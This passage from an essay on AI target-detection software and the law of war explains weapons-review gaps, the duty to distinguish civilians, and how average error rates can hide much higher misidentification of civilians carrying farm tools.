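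Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only advises staff is a means or method of warfare. If it isn't, a model that puts boxes around possible targets may never need an Article 36 review, however much its suppliers change it. New international rules could close that gap, but they look unlikely for now. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition in September 2026 had cast doubt on whether states would agree on any rules for autonomous weapons.

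### Unequal errors and the duty to distinguish

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under the protocol, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and if in doubt they must treat a person as a civilian. None of these rules sets a permitted error rate. Lawyers judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest mistake isn't automatically a violation.

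An average error rate can mislead a commander. Suppose a detector wrongly marks 10% of civilians carrying tools as armed, but only 1% of other civilians. If tool-carriers are 5% of the civilians in the test, the overall error rate is 1.45%. In a farming village at harvest time, where they might be 60% of civilians, the overall rate is 6.4%, although the rate for tool-carriers is 10% in both cases.

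SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes bias in military AI as skewed performance that depends on characteristics such as race, gender or class. In many places, whether a person carries a tool depends on their sex, age and work, so errors in recognising hoes mostly affect particular groups, even though carrying a tool isn't itself such a characteristic. The American and NATO principles both call for steps to reduce unintended bias, but neither sets an acceptable limit for differences between groups.

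An update can lower the average error rate while widening the gap between groups. If retraining cuts the error rate for most civilians from 1% to 0.5% but raises it for tool-carriers from 10% to 14%, the overall rate on the original test falls from 1.45% to about 1.2%. A tester who looks only at the overall rate would approve the new version. But in the village at harvest time, its error rate would be 8.6%, up from 6.4%.

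Correcting scores by order of arrival can also conflict with the rule on doubt. In the earlier example, an ambulance's estimated chance of being a tank rose from 20% to 69% because it was driving behind a tank. The law protects an ambulance because of what it is and how people use it, so a commander shouldn't treat the 69% as the result of a closer look at the vehicle.

Once testers report a 10% error rate for civilians with tools, a commander can no longer use the 1.45% average to justify trusting the detector in a field of farm workers. Failing to measure each group's error rate would be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, since a force that can buy the drones can plainly test 299 cases. Once the rates are measured, the approval can include a specific limit, such as a ban on using the detector's alarms about people near farmland until a version passes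 that test.
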